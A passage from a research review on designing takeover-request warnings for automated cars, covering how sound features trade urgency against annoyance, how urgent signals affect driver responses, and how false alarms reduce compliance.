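- the offset
- the duty cycle of the burst
- the duty cycle of the whole alert
- the silence between bursts
- the type of sound

Participants judged the sounds for three imagined situations, none of which was a takeover request: a collision warning, a navigation alert and an e-mail notification.

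All nine features affected both urgency and annoyance, but pulse length, interpulse interval, the duty cycle of the whole alert and the type of sound affected urgency much more than annoyance. Longer pulses raised urgency ratings by 0.80 standard deviations and annoyance ratings by only 0.28. If annoyance had followed urgency as closely as in Tan and Lerner's data, it would have risen by about 0.62. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sounds and listeners, but it suggests that longer pulses add less than half the annoyance that usually accompanies such an increase in urgency.

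The interpulse interval is the most useful of the four because shortening it speeds up the pulses, and speed strongly affects urgency in the power-law studies.

Loudness seems to be a poor way to convey urgency without annoying drivers. Singer, Lerner and colleagues (2015), in *Crash Warning Interface Metrics*, played warnings at 65, 70 and 75 decibels over recorded cabin noise. Louder signals were rated more noticeable, more urgent and more annoying, and the three ratings correlated highly. This may partly explain correlations like Tan and Lerner's, since the sounds that seem loudest in any collection will tend to seem both urgent and unpleasant.

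A warning must still be loud enough to hear over the noise in the car. At 60 mph on smooth asphalt, that noise is about 65 decibels, and music or open windows add about 10. Singer and colleagues report that in an on-road experiment, drivers often failed to hear 65-decibel signals over such noise, and the sounds they did hear seemed less urgent. Extra volume raised urgency ratings more with the window half down or in heavy rain than in a quiet cabin.

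Marshall and colleagues also asked how appropriate each sound was. People rated more urgent sounds as more appropriate for highly urgent situations, and more annoying sounds as less appropriate for situations of low urgency. If this carries over to takeover requests, drivers should accept a harsh sound for a failed sensor but resent the same sound at a motorway exit. The exit request is more like the navigation alert. Its designer can make the sound less urgent and less annoying with very little loss, because the driver has plenty of time.

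### Five criteria for an urgent warning

A driver who hears an unfamiliar sound has to decide what kind of message it is before its exact degree of urgency matters. In research for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, people's urgency ratings of driving situations fell into three groups: high threat, caution and no urgency. In *Urgency Coding Validations*, a report for the same agency, Lewis, Eisert and colleagues (2017) tested which sounds people promptly recognise as urgent collision warnings. They used four criteria from earlier experiments and added a fifth, short pulses, during the project.

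| Feature | Criterion for an urgent warning | Sounds in the first test that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency | At least 1000 Hz and below 2500 Hz | 700 Hz; 3000 Hz |
| Share of time at peak intensity | At least 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Harmonic components | At least 3 | 1 |
| Gap between pulses | More than 15 and at most 125 milliseconds | 344 milliseconds |
| Length of pulse | At most 200 milliseconds | 400 milliseconds (all but one sound) |

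The gap between pulses includes the time when a pulse is below 90% of its full intensity, as it rises or fades. A sound can therefore have a gap even if there is no silence between its pulses.

In the first test, participants at a desktop simulator followed another car at 50 mph while judging patterns on roadside billboards. After several minutes the car ahead slowed abruptly to 10 mph, and the participants heard one of seven sounds or nothing. Collisions did not differ significantly across these eight conditions, and a difference appeared only when the researchers pooled them into four groups. The sound that met all five criteria then had the fewest collisions, and the two sounds outside the frequency range had the most, more even than no warning. There is no obvious reason why a beep of the wrong pitch would be worse than silence, so this finding needs some caution.

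The second test used a moving-base simulator, in which distracted drivers met a similar emergency at 65 mph. Again, the warnings did not significantly change how many drivers crashed the first time. Among those who did crash, the average crash speed was 31 mph with the five-criteria sound and 45 mph without a warning.

The evidence is firmer on how people interpret a sound. On a Maryland toll road, participants driving at about 60 mph classified each of 17 sounds as an alarm, a notice about the car's status or a social notification such as an incoming message. With the music off, 84 to 98% of them classified the sounds that met the four original criteria as alarms. One alarm with a frequency below 1000 Hz seemed less urgent than the others. Participants took longer to classify sounds that met only some of the criteria than sounds that met nearly all or none, which is an argument against a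 takeover sound that is only moderately urgent.

Marshall and colleagues found that longer pulses are more urgent, whereas Lewis and colleagues recommend short ones, probably because the effect of pulse length depends on the gaps between pulses. When the gaps are long, a longer pulse makes sound fill more of the time. In Lewis and colleagues' sounds, the gap was only 18 milliseconds, so sound already filled nearly all the time. Halving the pulse from 400 to 200 milliseconds raised the rate from about 2.4 to 4.6 pulses per second, and faster pulses seem more urgent. Lengthening the pulses therefore makes sense for a slow chime but not for a rapid alarm.

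The other conflict is over frequency. Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that pulse rate conveys degrees of urgency more reliably than frequency, while Lewis and colleagues singled out frequency as especially important. Both can be right if a warning has to stay within a certain frequency band. A power law with a positive exponent cannot represent such a band because urgency under it always rises with frequency, which makes a 3000 Hz sound more urgent than the five-criteria sound at 1576 Hz.

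The criteria concern urgency alone. A sound can meet all five and still be one that drivers can't stand.

### Beeps, voices and vibration as takeover requests

For their takeover survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues recruited 3,000 people online, at $0.20 each, and after strict checks kept responses from 1,692 of them, in 91 countries. Respondents heard beeps, a bell, a horn, and a male and a female voice saying "Please take over!", then chose the most urgent and the most annoying of the five.

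Most people (53%) found the horn the most annoying sound, but only 26% found it the most urgent, compared with 31% for the male voice and 29% for the female voice. People also found the voices much more acceptable as takeover requests, rating the female voice 3.60 out of 5, the male voice 3.34 and the horn 2.27. The words in a spoken request convey much of the urgency, so the sound doesn't have to be harsh.

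A drawback of speech is that people tend to wait for the end of a message before they act. Speaking faster shortens the wait. Bazilinskyy, Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Usefulness and satisfaction of take-over requests for highly automated driving*, describe another online survey, in which 2,669 people each rated 10 of 140 spoken requests. Faster speech seemed more urgent, and the wording also mattered. The difference between male and female voices was generally small.

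The 2018 survey also included sounds that grew steadily louder over 1, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The researchers expected the 1-second rise to seem the most urgent, as if something were approaching fast. Respondents instead gave the 5-second rise the highest rating, 3.17 against 2.52 for the 1-second rise. The researchers suggest that the lack of a traffic scene may explain this, but the result also fits the 1989 finding that longer sounds seem more urgent.

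Respondents then chose signals for five takeover situations. For an accident just ahead, 46% wanted sound, light and vibration together, and 41% wanted all three for a technical failure. The most popular choice was sound alone for a motorway exit (28%) and sound with vibration for roadworks (26%). The pattern agrees with urgency mapping, although no option had a majority in any situation.

In Lewis and colleagues' road test, drivers noticed each of the nine seat vibrations at least 90% of the time, but most often interpreted each one as a social notification. In an earlier sorting experiment off the road, nearly 80% of participants classed a vibration as an alarm if its bursts were short and closely spaced and the whole signal lasted no more than a second. By contrast, seat vibration worked well as a takeover request in the simulator experiments that Bazilinskyy, Eriksson and colleagues summarise.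 Drivers took the wheel in time with seven seconds to spare before a hazard, and rated vibration both useful and satisfying. They rated beeps useful but not satisfying, and lights neither useful nor satisfying.

The results probably differ because of what the drivers knew. In the Maryland test they had to guess what a buzz in the seat meant, and people have learned from their phones that a buzz means a message. In the simulators a vibration had only one meaning. Vibration may therefore work for owners who have learned what it means but fail for someone driving a rental car. Satisfaction with beeps may also have been low partly because the simulator beeps were loud.

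Combining sound with vibration does not always help. Biondi, Leo and colleagues (2017), in *How to drive drivers nuts*, compared sound, vibration and combinations of the two as driver assistance warnings, not takeover requests. They measured urgency, annoyance and acceptability while varying the interpulse interval and the participants' mental workload. The combined signals seemed effective when workload was low, but their advantage disappeared as workload increased. A Level 3 driver absorbed in a difficult e-mail may be closer to the high-workload condition.

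### What a listening test leaves out

Sound design can weaken the link between urgency and annoyance but not remove it, since every feature that Marshall and colleagues tried affected both. The better options are faster pulses, a higher duty cycle and spoken words, played no louder than the cabin noise requires. How well this would work over a year of commuting is much less certain.

Singer and colleagues repeated their road experiment in a laboratory, with recorded cabin noise over headphones, and closely reproduced the results for detection, urgency and meaning. Ratings of how a sound comes across thus seem to be similar in the laboratory and on the road, so the use of headphones is not the main weakness of the evidence.

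A bigger problem is that participants heard the sounds so few times. Hellier and Edworthy's students took part in two half-hour sessions, and the survey respondents finished in about 17 minutes. We can't tell from first-day ratings whether a beep that is slightly irritating in a laboratory will become unbearable by the 300th motorway exit or whether the driver will stop noticing it.

Listeners in these studies also judged the sound, not the system's decision to play it. A groundless takeover request could infuriate a driver even if the carmaker had designed its pulses carefully.

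Rating studies also leave out surprise. Their listeners expect each sound, so the ratings cannot show how people would hear it in the middle of a film. Lewis and colleagues tried to test this on the toll road by playing an unexpected sound while the driver was reading a display. Drivers looked back at the road somewhat faster after the alarm than after the milder sounds, but with 17 people per group and no real danger, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

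Finally, the listeners were often young. Hellier and Edworthy's students were 18 to 27, and Russo and Jones's listeners averaged 21. Hearing usually deteriorates with age, first at high frequencies, so a harsh sound rich in harmonics may sound duller to an older driver. A takeover request that depends on a beep may not work at all for drivers with hearing loss, the subject of *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026).

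## What an urgent warning does to the driver's response

Listeners' ratings can't show whether an urgent sound makes drivers act sooner or drive better afterwards. To find out, researchers have to measure what happens between the signal and the first movement of the wheel or pedals. In experiments with collision warnings, urgent sounds have sped up drivers' responses by a few tenths of a second at best. With takeover requests, a signal that drivers can't miss clearly helps, but there is very little evidence that a harsher one helps further.

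### From the signal to the first steering movement

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone when the takeover request comes. A sudden sound or vibration draws attention automatically, which psychologists call an orienting response. The driver looks up at the road, puts the phone down and moves hands and feet to the controls. The driver also has to work out what the traffic is doing, decide whether to brake, change lanes or stay in the lane, and then act. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe similar stages. In practice the stages overlap, because the driver's hands can reach the wheel while the driver is still looking for the cause of the warning.

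Researchers use different endpoints when they time a driver's response. Hands-on time ends when the driver touches the wheel. Takeover time often ends when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Neither measure shows that the driver has understood the situation.

An urgent signal can help most at the first step, when the driver notices the request. A person who is waiting for a tone can react to it in about 0.15 seconds, so urgency can save little time for drivers who hear the request at once. The large gains must come from drivers who would otherwise notice it late or not at all.

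The time drivers take to move their hands seems to depend less on urgency. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another, perhaps because this step is largely a reflex. What the driver is holding matters more. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time.

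A plain alarm doesn't give drivers the information they need to understand the traffic. Eriksson and colleagues tested visual displays meant to help drivers choose between braking and changing lanes. The displays did not significantly affect drivers' first reaction to the takeover request, but drivers made the correct choice more often with two of them, a carpet and an arrow.

### Urgent collision warnings

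Wiese and Lee (2004), in *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, measured the early steps of the driver's response separately, but for collision warnings rather than takeover warnings. Sixteen drivers in a simulator handled e-mails by voice while following a car that sometimes braked suddenly. Half of the collision warnings were false. The urgent warning was almost continuous and 17 decibels louder than the mild one.

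After the urgent warning, drivers released the accelerator about 325 milliseconds sooner, but they took about 200 milliseconds longer to move their foot to the brake. Braking therefore began only about 130 milliseconds sooner. At 100 km/h a car covers 3.6 metres in that time, which can matter in a near-collision. Peak braking was slightly gentler, at 0.53 instead of 0.55 times the acceleration of gravity. Wiese and Lee interpret the slower foot movement as a sign of control, since a driver who has released the accelerator early doesn't have to rush.

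Their second experiment, with 16 other drivers, did not confirm the gain. They varied how densely sound filled the warning and how long it lasted. Neither feature significantly affected how soon drivers released the accelerator. The denser sound still lengthened the movement to the brake, from 0.79 to 1.05 seconds, which is harder to see as an advantage without an earlier release. Wiese and Lee suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on the release.

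Loudness could also explain the difference. The mild warning in the first experiment was only 7 decibels above the background noise in the simulator, while guidelines recommend at least 15. Earlier experiments had shown that drivers could hear it, but some of the 325 milliseconds may reflect how much easier the louder sound was to notice. In the first experiment, drivers also responded 350 milliseconds faster to the braking car in drives where the e-mail chime began and ended abruptly than in drives where it faded in and out. This result calls for caution too, because Wiese and Lee found it difficult to explain and it is as large as the effect of the warning.

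Drivers also rated the urgent warning more annoying than the mild one (5.3 against 4.4 out of 10) and reported a higher workload with it (2.08 against 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 7). In both experiments, workload was higher when drivers found the collision warning and the e-mail chime more annoying, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.52. These correlations don't show whether the annoyance or the workload came first, because a driver who is already struggling may find any sound irritating. The difference between the two warnings in the first experiment is better evidence that the sound itself raised the workload, although density and length had no such effect in the second experiment.

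Urgent sounds can also make people brake when there is no danger. In *Use of auditory icons as emergency warnings*, Graham (1999) seated participants in an experimental vehicle in front of a projected road scene and asked them to brake for impending collisions. The warning was a car horn, the sound of skidding tyres, a simple tone or a voice saying "ahead". Participants reacted faster to the horn and the tyres than to the tone and the voice, but they also braked more often in situations that did not involve a collision. A horn has a familiar meaning as well as an urgent sound, so urgency alone may not explain the result. But a driver who reacts the same way to a false takeover request could brake hard with traffic close behind, even though the car was driving safely.

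A warning can also affect how drivers handle the next event. In *Distracting Effects of Auditory Warnings on Experienced Drivers*, Fagerlönn (2010) tested this with professional truck drivers in a simulator, where a bus unexpectedly pulled out in front of the truck. Drivers who had heard the more urgent warning rated it more annoying and startling, and braked significantly harder for the bus. They also tended to brake later, but the differences in response time and time to collision were not significant.

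One possible reason is that high arousal narrows attention. Fagerlönn's doctoral thesis, *Designing Auditory Warning Signals to Improve the Safety of Commercial Vehicles* (2011), describes this as a problem when drivers must keep track of several things at once. Drivers usually have to do this in a takeover, because someone who has just looked up from a phone needs to know about the car ahead, the mirrors and the lane markings. The truck experiment shows that drivers braked harder, but it doesn't show that their attention narrowed, and they were already driving when they heard the warning.

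### Adding a tone to a takeover request

*The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014) tested takeover requests on sixteen participants, who read magazine articles in a moving-base simulator while the car drove itself at 50 km/h in dense motorway traffic. The car handed back control where the lane markings ended on a straight road, where temporary markings led through roadworks, and on a bend for no obvious reason. The request came at the moment the system reached its limit, so drivers had no advance warning.

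Half of the participants saw only a flashing symbol on the centre console. The other half also heard a one-second 1000 Hz tone, and the researchers regarded this combination as the more urgent request.

| | Symbol only | Symbol and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hands-on time | 6.19 s | 2.29 s |
| Median hands-on time | 2.04 s | 1.99 s |
| 95th percentile of hands-on time | 20.95 s | 5.57 s |
| Median of the largest deviation from the lane centre | 0.71 m | 0.40 m |

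The median response time was about two seconds with either the tone or the silent symbol, but the mean was almost four seconds shorter with the tone. The difference comes from the slow responses to the symbol, some of which took around 20 seconds, probably because the driver was reading and didn't see it. The tone prevented most of these long delays.

The tone also improved steering in the typical case, which hands-on times alone can't explain. Perhaps drivers who heard it looked straight at the road, while the others looked at the console first.

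Naujoks and colleagues expected the tone to help most in the difficult situations, and the averages fit that expectation. But the statistical test for this pattern was not significant, and with 43 usable responses from 16 people, the experiment could have missed a real one.

The comparison is between requests with and without sound, so it doesn't show whether a harsh tone works better than a mild one. It does support the United Nations rule against purely visual requests. Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage in other experiments. Drivers took control an average of 1.41 seconds sooner with an auditory request than with a purely visual one, and vibration had the same effect, though each figure comes from five or fewer studies.

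### An urgent situation is different from an urgent signal

In the meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues also sorted 492 of their 520 average takeover times by the urgency of the situation. The result is easy to misread as support for harsh alarms.

| Urgency of the situation | Main criteria | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No foreseeable collision, or at least 15 seconds to react | 3.95 s |
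| Medium | Possible collision or disturbance to others, or 8 to 15 seconds to react | 3.03 s |
| High | Immediate risk of collision, with 8 seconds or less to react | 2.25 s |

Drivers took control 1.7 seconds sooner in high-urgency situations than in low-urgency ones. These categories describe the traffic and the time available, not the warning sound. Zhang and colleagues did not code the intensity of the takeover requests because many papers did not report it. The high-urgency group also includes experiments in which researchers told participants to react as quickly as possible.

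One explanation for slow takeovers is that drivers use the time they have. A driver with 15 seconds can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over, and has no reason to hurry. The takeover time then shows how quickly the driver chose to act rather than how quickly they could have. A harsh sound might make the same driver hurry, but that would not necessarily be an improvement.

Drivers can react faster when they have less time, even if the warning is the same. In *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-Automated Vehicles*, Sanghavi, Jeon and colleagues had 24 people play a number puzzle in a simulated Level 3 car at 110 km/h. The takeover request came 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle. When the same tones came from straight ahead each time, average reaction times were 1.30, 2.01, 2.17 and 2.43 seconds, respectively.

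Drivers reacted more than a second faster in the 3-second condition, although the tones were identical and they could not have learned from them how much time was left. Fog limited visibility to about 100 metres, and at that speed the car covers 92 metres in three seconds, so the obstacle was coming into view at about the time of the request. In the other conditions it was still hidden. Drivers may also have noticed during a drive that they were getting little time, because each drive used only one of the four intervals.

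Average takeover times could hide a benefit of strong signals because they leave out drivers who never respond. A louder signal might prompt these drivers to take over, and the average could then rise because it would include some very slow responses. To judge a signal fairly, researchers would also have to report how many drivers missed it and how long the slowest took.

### Fast takeovers can be poor ones

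In Sanghavi and colleagues' experiment, drivers reacted fastest but drove worst when they had only three seconds to take over. They slowed the car more sharply than with any longer interval, reported a high workload and made unsafe, uncomfortable manoeuvres. Both workload and driving were better with seven seconds.

A 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues had already shown the same conflict. Drivers given five seconds to take over did so after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 seconds for those given seven. But the drivers given five seconds braked harder, swerved and failed to check their blind spots when changing lanes. According to Liang and colleagues, even drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the traffic.

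Liang and colleagues conclude from such studies that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then slowly worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. The researchers sketched this curve from the literature rather than fitting a model, and they call for experiments to measure its shape. The evidence for the initial improvement is much firmer than the evidence for the later decline, which depends partly on how drivers feel about long takeovers.

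Liang and colleagues used the time budgets recommended in several experiments to calculate that drivers should have an average of 6.0 seconds left after their first deliberate steering or braking input. That input came after 2.65 seconds on average. If an urgent sound brought it forward by 0.3 seconds, the driver would gain about 3% of the 8.65-second budget. The driver could easily lose that gain by then braking too hard or forgetting to look in the mirror.

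The pressure described so far comes from a lack of time. No experiment described here shows that a harsh sound creates the same pressure when there is plenty of time, though the harder braking in Fagerlönn's simulator suggests that it might. Such an effect is most likely with an early request, when the driver hears an alarm, looks up and sees nothing wrong because the exit or the roadworks are still hundreds of metres away. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take very early requests for false alarms and decide not to respond.

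### Different signals or one strong one

Urgency mapping would avoid this, because an early request would sound mild. Roche and Brandenburg (2018) asked whether the urgency of takeover requests that combine sound and vibration should match the criticality of the situation. To test this directly, a study has to give drivers mild and harsh requests in both relaxed and critical situations. If it uses only the matching pairs, any benefit could come from either the sound or the situation.

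Matching a warning's perceived urgency to the urgency of the situation reduces annoyance at planned takeovers and allows drivers to respond to a harsh signal before they know its cause. Wiese and Lee offer only limited support for this principle. They expected workload to fall when a collision warning seemed much more urgent than an e-mail chime. The correlation between this difference in urgency and workload was −0.03 in the first experiment and −0.22 in the second, weaker both times than the correlation between annoyance and workload. They conclude that urgency should take priority in critical warnings with few false alarms, and that low annoyance matters more in other warnings.

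The alternative to urgency mapping is to use one strong signal for every takeover request. Drivers then need to learn only one sound, and practice has a large effect. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took control one second faster at the second takeover in an experiment than at the first. A commuter would hear the single signal at every motorway exit and know what to do. With urgency mapping, the harsh signal might sound only a few times a year, always when the driver has the least time to work out what it means.

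Drivers may also fail to notice fine differences in urgency. Wiese and Lee's drivers heard one version of the collision warning per drive and rated it afterwards. They gave the urgent and mild versions almost identical urgency scores (4.93 and 4.98 out of 10). The scores did not differ significantly in the second experiment either, although listeners in an earlier study had scored sounds of the same two densities 61 and 38 for urgency. The drivers did rate collision warnings as more urgent than e-mail chimes, so they seem to have judged urgency by the subject of the message rather than the sound of its pulses. Drivers would probably gain little from five levels of takeover request, but two clearly different requests could still work.

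Designers who worry most about a missed warning favor a single strong signal. Fagerlönn found that vehicle developers may follow a "better safe than sorry" strategy for highly urgent warnings, paying little attention to annoyance and startle. Truck drivers were more likely than developers to think it important that even these warnings not be too annoying. Drivers who hear a sound every day have good reason to care how annoying it is, but their preferences don't show which warning is safer.

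One compromise is a two-step request, in which a mild announcement precedes the alarm. In the online study *Drivers’ Individual Design Preferences of Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Driving*, Brandenburg and Epple (2019) showed 53 people film clips of eight requests. Participants rated the two-step versions more useful than the one-step versions (65 against 56 out of 100) and more intuitive (72 against 64). But only the two-step versions mentioned the roadworks ahead, so people may have liked the explanation more than the extra step. Brandenburg and Epple also cite a simulator study in which drivers preferred two steps but took longer to take over. That delay is harmless if the first step comes early enough, and may even give drivers time to look around.

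The interval between the steps of a warning probably matters. In Wiese and Lee's first experiment, an e-mail chime 0.3 seconds before a collision warning delayed the driver's response by 240 milliseconds. In the second, a chime one second before the warning made the response 270 milliseconds faster, perhaps because drivers were already preparing for the e-mail task. An early announcement of a takeover could prepare drivers in the same way, while an unrelated chime just before an urgent request could delay their response.

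Two levels of warning seem better than either a finely graded scale or one harsh alarm for everything. The car can choose between them by whether a request comes from its planned route or from an unexpected problem, so it doesn't have to estimate urgency from uncertain sensor data. A mild first signal is acceptable at a motorway exit, because a driver who misses it still has time to respond to the stronger one. After a sensor failure there may not be time for a second signal, so the strong one should come at once. It should also come at once if another car cuts in while the mild signal for the exit is still sounding.

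## How false alarms reduce compliance: the cry-wolf effect

After several groundless warnings, people tend to respond to the next one less often, more slowly or half-heartedly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Experimenters have found it with electric shocks, cockpit sounds and collision warnings. Its size varies a great deal, and in one driving experiment, drivers were more responsive with a system that often gave unnecessary warnings than with a perfectly accurate one. None of the experiments described here tested false takeover requests.

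### Breznitz's cancelled shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of experiments on the effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) summarise the basic procedure in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*. Participants were warned that they would receive an electric shock in three minutes. Until then they could press a pedal to weaken the shock, but this cost them money. The experimenter then announced that the shock would not come, and repeated the session three times.

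Breznitz recorded whether participants pressed the pedal to protect themselves, how many times, and how long they waited before the first press. After cancelled shocks, fewer participants pressed the pedal, and those who still used it pressed fewer times and started later. These measures roughly correspond to a driver failing to respond to a takeover warning, preparing only partly, or reaching for the wheel late.

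Breznitz's participants lost nothing by waiting, because the pedal worked at any time before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves still pressed it as soon as the warning began, so a later press probably reflected reluctance rather than a plan to use the available time. In a car, the same reluctance would use up part of a ten-second time budget.

Unlike false alarms caused by a sensor error, these involved a threat that existed until the experimenter withdrew it, and participants knew it was gone. According to Zhang, Lu and colleagues, Breznitz expected a cry-wolf effect from both kinds, because either the warning or the threat itself loses credibility. Lees and Lee's results with collision warnings suggest otherwise.

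Breznitz also found that compliance rose markedly after a true alarm. This suggests that people give the latest alarm extra weight, or that a real shock is hard to forget. If they judged alarms only by the proportion that had been true, one true alarm after three false ones would still lead them to expect only 25% of alarms to be true.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a simulated automated car. While drivers played a game on a tablet, a voice asked them to monitor the road whenever the car approached a zebra crossing. Pedestrians stepped out at two of the five crossings, followed by a takeover request, but nothing happened at the other three.

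Every driver looked up after every monitoring request, on average within 0.7 seconds. Their experience affected whether they also got their hands and feet ready. At the third request, three of the six drivers who had not yet had to take over prepared their hands, and none of the four with usable foot recordings prepared their feet. Among drivers who had already taken over twice, all three with hand data prepared their hands, and all four with foot data prepared their feet.

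These groups are tiny. The drivers also probably expected at least one emergency in a 14-minute session, so each quiet crossing may have made the next one seem more dangerous, which would hide part of any cry-wolf effect. Drivers on an ordinary commute don't expect an emergency, and true alarms are too rare to restore their compliance often.

### Matching the odds or weighing the costs

Breznitz's results show that people learn from false alarms, but not what they learn. People may estimate how often the alarm is right and respond about that often. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* with 138 students, who had to answer alarms while doing a demanding task that required both thought and coordination. Either 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red signal with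 an aircraft cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency.

About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

Someone who matches their response rate to an alarm system's reliability would answer 30% of the alarms if the system is 30% reliable, and 90% if it is 90% reliable. Reliability here means positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. If nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones, matching causes avoidable mistakes. For example, if 30 of 100 alarms are true, a person who answers 30 at random will on average answer 21 false alarms and ignore 21 true ones, for a total of 42 mistakes. Ignoring every alarm would produce only 30. At 90% reliability, matching produces 18 mistakes on average and answering every alarm produces 10.

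The other possibility is that people weigh the costs of the two mistakes. If C_M is now the cost of ignoring a true alarm and C_FA that of acting on a false one, it makes sense to act when

PPV × C_M > (1 − PPV) × C_FA

At 30% reliability, a person should act if ignoring a true alarm is more than 2.3 times as bad as acting on a false one. At 90%, they should act unless acting on a false alarm is more than nine times as bad as ignoring a true one. The table shows what the two accounts predict.

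| What the person does | Alarms answered at 30% reliability | Alarms answered at 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the probability | 30% | 90% |
| Weighs costs; ignoring a true alarm is 10 times as bad as a needless response | All | All |
| Weighs costs; both mistakes are equally bad | None | All |
| Weighs costs; a needless response is 20 times as bad as ignoring a true alarm | None | None |

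If ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, the best policy is to ignore a system that is wrong 70% of the time, so an unanswered alarm is not always a sign of carelessness. The same calculation supports obeying takeover requests even if most are false. If 9% are true, the driver should still take over as long as ignoring a true request is more than about ten times as bad as taking over unnecessarily.

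An experimenter could separate the two accounts by making the consequences of ignoring a true warning more serious while keeping the warning's reliability constant. Probability matching predicts that drivers would respond at the same rate, while the account in which they weigh consequences predicts that they would respond more often. Lees and Lee cite earlier research in which drivers' compliance with warnings depended on how severe the event was, which fits the second account better.

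Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that people may keep using an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better without it. Researchers know little about how users weigh false alarms against missed warnings. According to Ugarov and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, designers have had no guidance on this beyond the assumption that users weigh the two errors equally.

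Drivers can also look at the road before deciding whether to respond. If 30% of alarms have a visible cause, a driver who responds only to those has the same response rate as one who responds to 30% at random. But the driver who looks first doesn't ignore any true alarm whose cause is visible, a difference that response rate alone doesn't show.

False alarms may delay people's responses without preventing them, because people take time to check whether an alarm is real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, examined how a warning's PPV affects response time, and their results are part of the evidence that people respond more slowly after many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe likewise thought operators were more likely to check most alarms after a delay than to ignore them completely. They added that the delay could make the decision more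 accurate, because more information arrives in the meantime.

### False alarms, misses and reliance

A driver's trust also matters when no warning is sounding. In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the PPV, and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent periods in which there is no danger. False alarms lower the PPV, while misses lower the NPV. A driver whose car warns too often but never misses a danger should therefore hesitate when a warning sounds, but feel safe reading the rest of the time.

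Wickens and Colcombe tested this division with student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert helped them find these conflicts. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, the standard alert made ten false alarms and ten misses per 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold raised false alarms to 16 and cut misses to four. By these counts, the PPV fell from 78% to 72%, while the NPV rose from 71% to 82%.

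As Meyer's analysis predicts, the pilots complied less with the second alert but did better at the joystick task, presumably because they spent less time checking the display while the alert was silent. They also judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can justify extra false alarms because misses appear to be harmful. The comparison is between two experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

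In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses lowered only reliance, but false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. They published this result as a journal article in 2007. In other experimental results, with aids whose reliability ranged from 55 to 100%, false alarms mainly harmed compliance and misses mainly harmed reliance, but false alarms also did some harm to reliance, and misses to compliance.

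A false alarm doesn't logically imply anything about whether a system will miss hazards, but it may be reasonable for drivers to draw a conclusion from it. Frequent false alarms can mean that the designer chose a cautious threshold, which makes the system's silence especially trustworthy. They can also mean that the sensors are poor and miss hazards too. Drivers usually can't tell which explanation is right. They also notice false alarms easily but may never notice a miss that has no consequences.

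Lower reliance makes Level 3 automation less useful to the driver, but a driver who has just looked at the road is better prepared for a takeover. Lower compliance has no such benefit. However, Wickens and Colcombe's pilots performed better with more false alarms and fewer misses, so Dixon and colleagues' findings don't justify accepting more misses to avoid false alarms.

### Unreliable collision warnings

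In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (2003), Bliss and Acton tested collision alarms that were 50, 75 or 100% reliable on drivers in a simulator. Drivers reacted to the alarms and swerved more appropriately when the alarms were more reliable, though even reliable alarms did not always prevent a collision. Lees and Lee cite this work among the evidence that false alarms may lead drivers to confirm the danger themselves before acting.

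The burden of such confirmation may depend on where the driver has to look. Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, tested 40 drivers in a simulator while an arithmetic task occasionally drew their eyes from the road. Alarms warned of a hazard in front, a drift out of the lane to either side, or a car approaching fast from behind. Each driver made one drive with 24 true and 8 false alarms and another with 8 true and 24 false.

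Drivers reacted to hazards in front and to lane drifts about as quickly with the unreliable system as with the reliable one. They were slower with the unreliable system only when a car approached from behind, and the share of correct responses to that alarm fell from 86% to 58%. The size of the drop is uncertain because a fifth of the data for this alarm were inconclusive. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a driver can check the road ahead at a glance but has to search the mirror for a car behind. A takeover request with no visible cause is even harder to check.

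One result doesn't fit a simple cry-wolf effect. Drivers correctly took no action after 98.3% of the false alarms in the reliable drive, but after only 60.7% in the unreliable one. If they had just learned to ignore alarms, they would have ignored more of the false ones. An alarm sounded every 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers seem to have become worse at deciding which alarms needed a response. They also overestimated their ability to detect false alarms.

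Unreliable warnings can lead to needless manoeuvres as well as missed or late responses. Researchers who measure only how often drivers respond could mistake the needless manoeuvres for good compliance.

### Lees and Lee's false and unnecessary alarms

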